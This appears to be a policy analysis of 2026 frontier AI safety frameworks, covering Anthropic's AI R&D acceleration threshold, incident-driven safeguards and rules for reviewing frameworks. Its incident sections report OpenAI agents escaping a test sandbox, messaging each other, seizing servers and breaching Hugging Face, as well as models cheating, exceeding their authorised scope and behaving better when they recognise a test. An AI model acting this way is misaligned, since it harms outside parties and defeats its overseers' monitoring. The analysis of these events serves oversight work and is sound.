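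Anthropic also had to explain why progress had sped up in 2025. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the increase, but it believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace through mid-July, the report's cut-off date. The cause affects whether the threshold applies, because a doubling that came mainly from hiring or computing power wouldn't meet the policy's condition about automation.

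### How METR measured the acceleration

METR spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, investigating the pace of research inside Anthropic. The company shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

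METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted the trend before and after October 2025 and estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9x. An outsider tracking only public releases could easily fail to notice if the threshold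 were crossed.

After also considering other evidence, METR judged that the pace was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was about 80%. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted.

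Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted people and did little research fully on its own. METR saw some signs that this would soon change. It found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that looked likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this view, because it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as more information came in.

METR's estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at choosing which research to do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate how well AI handles messy work inside real companies. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, and he complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have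 been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

The estimate could also be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently increased further, and METR found that the index had at times understated the growth in what models could do in practice. A pace averaged over a full year will lag behind the current pace if research is still speeding up.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the line in July?

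METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic's August argument the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its threshold by that date. METR calls this an "early warning threshold", so a company could cross it before its models became seriously dangerous.

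METR had read the private version of the August report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than 2 was therefore literally true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reported that criticism.

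The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's October estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, gives a sense of that uncertainty. If the error above the central estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. This calculation is rough because the interval covers benchmark growth but not every condition in the policy.

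Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15, though that is compatible with a substantial chance that it had. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, who described her colleagues' work in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

The disagreement would matter less if Anthropic's policy, which set a number for the pace of progress, had also specified how likely a doubling had to be. A company that acted whenever it couldn't rule out a doubling would have acted by July, while one that required a probability above 50% might reasonably have waited.

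### A determination in a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. It filed a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to investors, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26. Anthropic revised it a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and again on November 10. Zinner compared the three versions of the passage on AI research.

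| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
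| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic based its decision on expectations and its overall pace rather than on current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any of those models as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the second amendment can both be right because there are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its research staff, so the model did not meet the threshold in the first way. The second way concerns a series of models, and Anthropic can include ones that don't exist yet. Suppose a company has been progressing 1.9 times as fast as its baseline and expects its next two models to raise that to 2.3 times. It can say that it expects a doubling even though no finished model meets the threshold.

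The distinction also affects what Anthropic has to protect. Mythos 5.2 would not need safeguards if they applied only to models that met the threshold. But if the company's pace triggers them, Anthropic has to protect the whole research process, including the internal models it uses to build the next generation.

Because Anthropic relied on expectations, it also did not have to say whether it had already crossed the threshold in July. It did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders therefore cannot later compare the forecast with the result to judge whether Anthropic acted too early or too late.

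### How late the evidence arrives

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of the evidence about acceleration comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score measures a finished model, months after researchers did the work that sped up its development.

The delay can be long even with a good index. If the pace doubles from the earlier baseline of 15 points a year, models gain an extra 1.25 points a month. If individual models usually fall within three points of the trend, the extra growth takes about two and a half months to stand out. If new research also takes six months to reach a finished, tested model, the company would notice the change after about eight and a half months. By then, its researchers would have made progress that would have taken 17 months at the old pace.

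In Anthropic's case, METR dated the change to about October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. Arranging and carrying out an outside investigation accounted for some of that delay. But a company that waited for such evidence before building safeguards would have started very late.

A leading indicator would measure the research itself. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades AI's role in the company's research from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AL4 covered 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

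That is a striking change in six months, and it would have been visible well before the next generation of models finished training. But it is hard to convert into a pace of progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also collaborated on more than 90% of the work. A company could still investigate further when Claude's share jumps, without treating the jump as proof that progress had doubled.

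### The baseline and the cause

A trigger based on a ratio depends as much on the baseline as on current progress. If the index now rises by 28.5 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 with a baseline of 15, just over 2 with a baseline of 14, and about 1.7 with a baseline of 17, even though the recent scores are the same.

The expected pace without AI is especially hard to estimate because Anthropic can't observe it. The company would have to work out how fast it would be moving today with the same staff and computing power but without its models. This gets harder every year as employees organise more of their work around AI and fewer of them can say how long a task would take by hand.

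METR's figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, the other 20% alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18 times its old level. Measured against that counterfactual pace, the acceleration in October was 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6, which is well short of a doubling. The old trend and the counterfactual are both defensible baselines, but Anthropic is close to the threshold only when measured against the old trend.

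The condition about causes is looser, requiring only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate comfortably satisfies it. A loose condition seems sensible for an early warning, because proving exactly how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI might take years, and the company would be speeding up in the meantime.

### Evidence the public can't see

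Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the forecasts for future models, which would be especially useful for judging the November determination.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic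 was still assessing.

The argument about competitors is serious, because a detailed account of which AI tools and methods had doubled the pace of research would be valuable to any rival company. It applies less clearly to the forecasts. Anthropic could have published the acceleration it expected from its next models without explaining how it would achieve it. Rivals might learn something about Anthropic's plans from a single number, but not how to copy them.

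Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports complaints from people with different views of the danger. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the public debate urgently needed better and more concrete evidence. Critics also questioned how well METR can check Anthropic when its access depends on the company's cooperation.

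METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the argument.

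Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this earlier review but made no redactions. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration team had studied much more sensitive data. That deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but METR could make less of the evidence public.

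### What Anthropic does next

Anthropic's most ambitious plan for the threshold is to reach a state its policy calls "eyes on everything", in which the company would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for misaligned goals, and internal tests that find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

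Some monitoring was already in place before the determination. Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions. A second system reviewed records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions the monitoring missed.

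The policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold but was still "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

The 30-day rule for internal models doesn't clearly fill that gap, because a determination about expected future models might not start its clock.

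On November 5, McCandlish had promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its policy and which new safety and security measures it was taking. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anyone following the company's safety pages would have had to read a stock-market filing to learn that it had crossed one of its most important thresholds.

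## Incidents, failed safeguards and alignment tests as triggers

Several of the biggest safety changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 came from evidence other than capability tests, including a break-in during testing, filters that had been off for months, and worrying results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Capability tests don't measure whether the safeguards are switched on, or whether the model will stay within its instructions when a task goes badly.

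A company can schedule a capability test, but an incident can lead to stronger safeguards only after someone notices it and a report reaches a person with the authority to act. OpenAI staff first saw agents escape onto the internet more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What companies promise to do

Most frameworks have detailed rules for capability thresholds and much looser ones for incidents. METR finds that many of them commit the company to halting development if "capabilities of concern emerge" before it has suitable safeguards. A company could keep this commitment and still continue development after its model had attacked someone.

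OpenAI's only commitment covering harm or near-harm in use is a loose promise to reassess safeguards in light of "new evidence". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) provides evidence of this kind on misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic tries to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It thinks AI adds more danger across an attack as a whole than in writing exploits at scale. If so, benchmarks of exploit-writing don't measure a large part of the risk.

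The rules are strictest for missing or broken safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both require safeguards for models past certain thresholds, so a filter that isn't running violates that requirement regardless of the model's test scores, though someone still has to discover the fault.

A new jailbreak, or way around the misuse filters, is harder to classify. Anthropic commits to searching for jailbreaks, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend stronger safeguards. But OpenAI hasn't said how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so outsiders can't tell how serious a jailbreak would have to be before the company restricted a model.

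Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's promises were weakest for models that exceed their instructions. Its 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document tied to American and European legal requirements, covers models used inside the company only "in some cases". Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models addresses the danger of models exceeding their instructions more directly, but it doesn't require new safeguards.

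### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure their full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

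OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
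| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

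The July 5 response was a quick, competent security repair, but it treated the problem as a faulty server, and the same models went back to the same kind of test two days later. By July 8, agents had found another way out. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* centres on this admission.

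According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20 the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

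OpenAI wasn't running its best monitoring on the prototype. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. If a company monitors only the models it considers dangerous and wrongly judges a model to be safe, it also loses the monitoring that might have exposed the mistake.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June and everything OpenAI did after the July 19 alert, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why people did not act sooner.

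### From paused training to new requirements

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then approved each type of work separately. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the prototype, but it missed a copy from the same family of models, which it found and shut down on July 29.

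OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and stopped other work until that work met a new security standard, however long that took. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The open-ended stop is stricter than a pause with a fixed end date, because teams can't wait it out.

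On August 18 OpenAI said it would change the Preparedness Framework itself. Press reports called this a rewrite, while OpenAI's post used the word "evolve" and described an approach that would extend beyond the existing framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach. The other reason was OpenAI's doubts about Astra's hacking ability.

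OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, Help Net Security reported. According to the later technical report, another model in Astra's family had regained administrator control of OpenAI's internal systems on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. The break-in and the capability finding were separate triggers, but the models involved were fairly closely related.

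Under the most useful new rule, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also planned thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with three possible responses: immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next one. Its description of the plan doesn't give the level of misbehaviour that would trigger each response.

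OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

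By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases in addition to its safety reviews before internal use and public release. It monitored frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment with tools, and wanted to train frontier models without live internet access. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, highlighted a central "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

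OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework by that date, three months after announcing the change. In September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The new practices may well be stricter than the old document, but they are scattered over blog posts, so OpenAI can drop one without amending its framework.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

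OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's November post lists the model among those it held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

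It is not clear that a capability threshold would have produced this decision. OpenAI had already designated the earlier Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and released it with restrictions. If its successor was about equally capable, the framework would have allowed the same treatment. OpenAI's confidence that the model would do only what it was told had changed, and the 2025 framework has no threshold for that.

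Alignment tests are attractive as triggers because they can give a warning before anyone is harmed, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public product's instructions and software instead of the bare research set-up. A developer that wants to use such a test as a trigger has to specify which set-up counts. The bare set-up is closer to the conditions of research, where the July agents were running.

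Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers measure this effect and set levels at which it blocks further progress. OpenAI has not published the score that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, or the score that would allow its release.

### Anthropic's missing biology filters

Anthropic introduced biology classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but they did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models until April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's August risk report.

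Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and someone hired to probe for dangerous answers wouldn't have needed a jailbreak to get them. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

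The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so reviewers received no warning. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62 others. This is reassuring about what happened, as far as one model's reading can be trusted, but it is little evidence of how much danger the gap created.

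Anthropic then revised its February verdict on chemical and biological risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade" that left the risk rated no higher than "low". Anthropic separately raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". When it published the February report, the contractor filters had been off for about nine months. Even if its assessment of the models was accurate, the verdict was wrong because it relied on a protection that part of the traffic didn't have.

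A company can catch a silent failure like this by regularly sending a harmless test request, which the filter should block, through every route into the model. If a filter fails at a random moment and the company checks every T days, the fault goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. Here the fault was present from the beginning, so the first check would have caught it. The contractors produced around 400,000 exchanges a day, so with a weekly check, at most about 2.8 million would have gone through unfiltered, or 2% of the actual total.

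Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also breached real systems, at three organisations, because of misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 31 post, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the incidents led the company to stop work without a new finding about what its models could do.

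Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports, but disclosures like the filter gap changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would reveal them all. If he is right that the company did not have to reveal them, the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### How long it takes to notice and act

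The delay between an incident and the response has several parts:

total delay = time to notice + time to report + time to decide + time to stop the activity

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic went wrong at different points.

| Case | Time to notice | What happened after that |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May 2026 | Noticed at about the time it happened | Response leaders still unaware of the message board in early July |
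| OpenAI agents take over an internal server, June 26 | 1 day | 8 more days until OpenAI took the server offline |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, July 11 | 8 days | Test blocked within about a day; last related model shut down after 10 |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, September 20 | 15 minutes | A person began reviewing the case 3 minutes later |
| Anthropic's contractor filters, from May 2025 | About 11 months | Gap closed in April 2026; public told in August |

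Better detection would have made the biggest difference at Anthropic. At OpenAI in May and June, the people who saw the problem did not stop it. If noticing, reporting and deciding each go right 80% of the time, all three go right in only about half of all incidents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Perfect monitoring would raise that figure only to 64%.

The September case went much better. A research model got limited internet access through a gap in the network controls, and OpenAI's new monitoring caught it. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. When the company ran the new system on a simulation of the July incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

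That simulation calls for some caution because OpenAI had already studied the July incident closely and improved its ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. An early alarm also helps only if people respond differently than they did on June 27. The September result is better evidence because it involved a new escape route and a real response.

Telling the public adds another delay. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing such cases, along with six examples. OpenAI had discovered one of them 38 days earlier, another 69 days earlier, and others 114 days earlier, on May 25, going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It had often saved up cases to report together, and called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue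 AI incidents*.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. An incident like the Hugging Face breach, with outside victims to notify, would almost certainly count as complex, so the deadlines apply only to less serious cases. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Legal duties to report incidents are separate from this voluntary process.

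### Is it too late to learn from incidents?

Waiting for an incident before strengthening safeguards means accepting at least one incident. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal regulation, rejects this approach, objecting that outside reviewers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. It would have the government define hazard levels and put independent examiners inside the companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also warns that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that dangers now emerge while models are still in development.

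For biological weapons this objection is decisive. Nobody should have to wait for an attack to learn that a filter was too weak.

But real failures also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in its internal tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents facing what may have been impossible tasks looked for other ways to get the answer. A capability score would only have counted those tasks as failures. The breach prompted OpenAI to review its training records, which showed that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training. Even the federal proposal calls for its hazard levels to be tested against real incidents.

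Counting near-misses as triggers would resolve much of the disagreement. The agents' escape in May did no known damage to Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before the breach. Stopping one test for a few days causes little disruption. With a cut-off of 1%, the June responders should have stopped the test unless they were at least 99% sure it was safe. It's hard to see how they could have been that sure when they had just traced suspicious network activity to agents using a server in ways nobody intended.

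## When the framework itself must be reviewed: company rules and law

OpenAI changed its monitoring and training rules within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, but by mid-November it had not replaced the April 2025 edition of its framework. It may still have kept its commitment to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. A review that changes nothing satisfies this clause, which doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a review took place.

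Loose review triggers like this one were normal while the frameworks were voluntary. California law and the European Union's code of practice now require large developers to review their frameworks, and New York law will do so from January 2027. The new rules set the interval between reviews and require some disclosure, but companies still write most of the triggers themselves.

### Seven review clauses

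Anthropic's clause in the table below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. The other clauses are worded as METR quoted them in December 2025. Google has since issued version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026.

| Developer | Regular review | What brings a review forward | Who approves changes | Publication of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed interval | The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates "as needed" | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the date they take effect, with a changelog |
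| OpenAI | At least once a year | Nothing specified | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | At least once a year | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate or the company isn't following it | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them | Not specified |
| Meta | No fixed interval | Nothing specified | Not specified | Not specified |
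| xAI | No fixed interval | Nothing specified | Not specified | The company "intend[s]" to publish updates |
| Microsoft | A discussion every six months | Nothing specified | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them | "Where appropriate", when the company adopts them |
| Amazon | At least once a year | "Significant technological developments" | Not specified | Not specified |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and almost threefold between Microsoft's six-monthly discussions. An annual schedule therefore also needs a trigger for earlier review after certain events, and only Google and Amazon, of these seven developers, name one. Amazon's is hard to apply because "significant" developments in AI happen most months.

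Anthropic has no fixed interval for revising its policy, yet it issued five editions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes came from questions about what the policy meant. Anthropic says that after version 3.0, readers pointed out that its threshold for AI research could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specified faster progress. Further discussion raised the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress have slowed. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

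So a company can revise its framework often without promising to. But Meta's clause would let it leave its framework unchanged for years without missing a promised review.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a more concrete trigger. If one of its models reaches a capability threshold, G42 must add a more advanced threshold to its framework, with stronger safeguards. It also promises an annual outside review of the framework. The capability trigger is a good idea because a framework is least useful just after a model has reached the highest level it describes.

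A review can also cover whether the company followed its framework, as Google's clause explicitly does. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, though the reviewers don't judge whether its conclusions about risk were right. Anthropic's board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations.

### The European code

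The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the review triggers.

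Under the chapter, as METR reproduces it, the developer first runs light evaluations during development, at trigger points it chooses. These evaluations can be automated. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or "affordances", such as the tools it can use. The developer must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. Depending on what it learns, it broadens its assessment or carries out a full one. It must always carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

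The developer explains in a Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". At least every six months, it must also send an updated report for its most capable models on the market to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers.

This trigger can fire even if the model hasn't changed. For example, under the code's wording, finding a gap like Anthropic's missing biology filters would be a reason to rewrite the justification at once, whatever the model scored on its latest tests.

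A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the date it puts the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". Google's clause uses much the same language but leaves out "or will be". Those words cover problems a company can foresee. For example, a developer in OpenAI's position in August, with a possibly Critical model and an update to its framework still outstanding, would have to start the assessment without waiting for the formal designation.

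The assessment has two parts:

- The developer examines whether the framework suits the risks of its models, given how it develops and deploys them now and expects to over the next 12 months.
- It also examines whether it has followed the framework. It has to record any lapses since the last assessment, explain them, and set out what it will do to prevent more.

The second part would make admissions like Anthropic's 2024 list of lapses a regular exercise. If the assessment shows that the framework needs changing, the signatory must update it "without undue delay" and include a version number and a changelog that gives reasons. The AI Office gets the full text within five business days. The signatory can limit what it publishes to a summary, and has to publish that only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

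Another measure in the chapter is an implicit review trigger. For every systemic risk, the framework must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the developer must therefore add a new one, much as at G42. After Astra, OpenAI would need to define a level beyond Critical if it relied on its Preparedness Framework alone to satisfy the code. However, it has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, and the duty would apply to whichever document it uses for the code.

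### Writing the clauses: METR's model framework

A developer turning these requirements into a policy can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary company and marked which passages come from the European code, which from California law and which from neither.

The code leaves the trigger points for light evaluations open, so the template fills them in. The imaginary company tests its model:

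- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before it gives new teams access to the model;
- before it gives the model new tools or other abilities;
- before it uses the model to run significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

Several of these conditions are easy to check. An employee can tell whether a new team has received access and look up whether a test came first. The list also covers internal use well, which is where several of the 2026 incidents began. METR leaves space for the company to justify its trigger points. This is sensible because a trigger at each doubling of compute could suit one developer but be too coarse for another.

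Under the template, a company does a full assessment after any material change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies, how the company has configured it, or the assumptions behind the decision that its risks were acceptable. The company also does one every six months for its most capable models on the market. The six-month assessment isn't required if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model the company has already assessed. The exception for models about to be replaced saves work, but a company could rely on it for too long if the replacement were repeatedly delayed.

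An earlier version of the template, from August 2025, gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches this tier if it can, with good elicitation, solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities.

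METR's summary includes a commitment to assess the framework at least once a year and to update it after material changes that could undermine its adequacy or the company's adherence to it. This follows the code closely and is just as vague about what counts as "material". A developer could add a few specific events that would trigger an assessment. For example, it could promise to begin one within ten days of discovering that a required safeguard was not running, and to publish the result within 60 days. That clause would have applied to Anthropic's filters without any argument over the word "material".

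METR says it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company that copied it would have clearer triggers but might still have inadequate safeguards.

### California's SB 53

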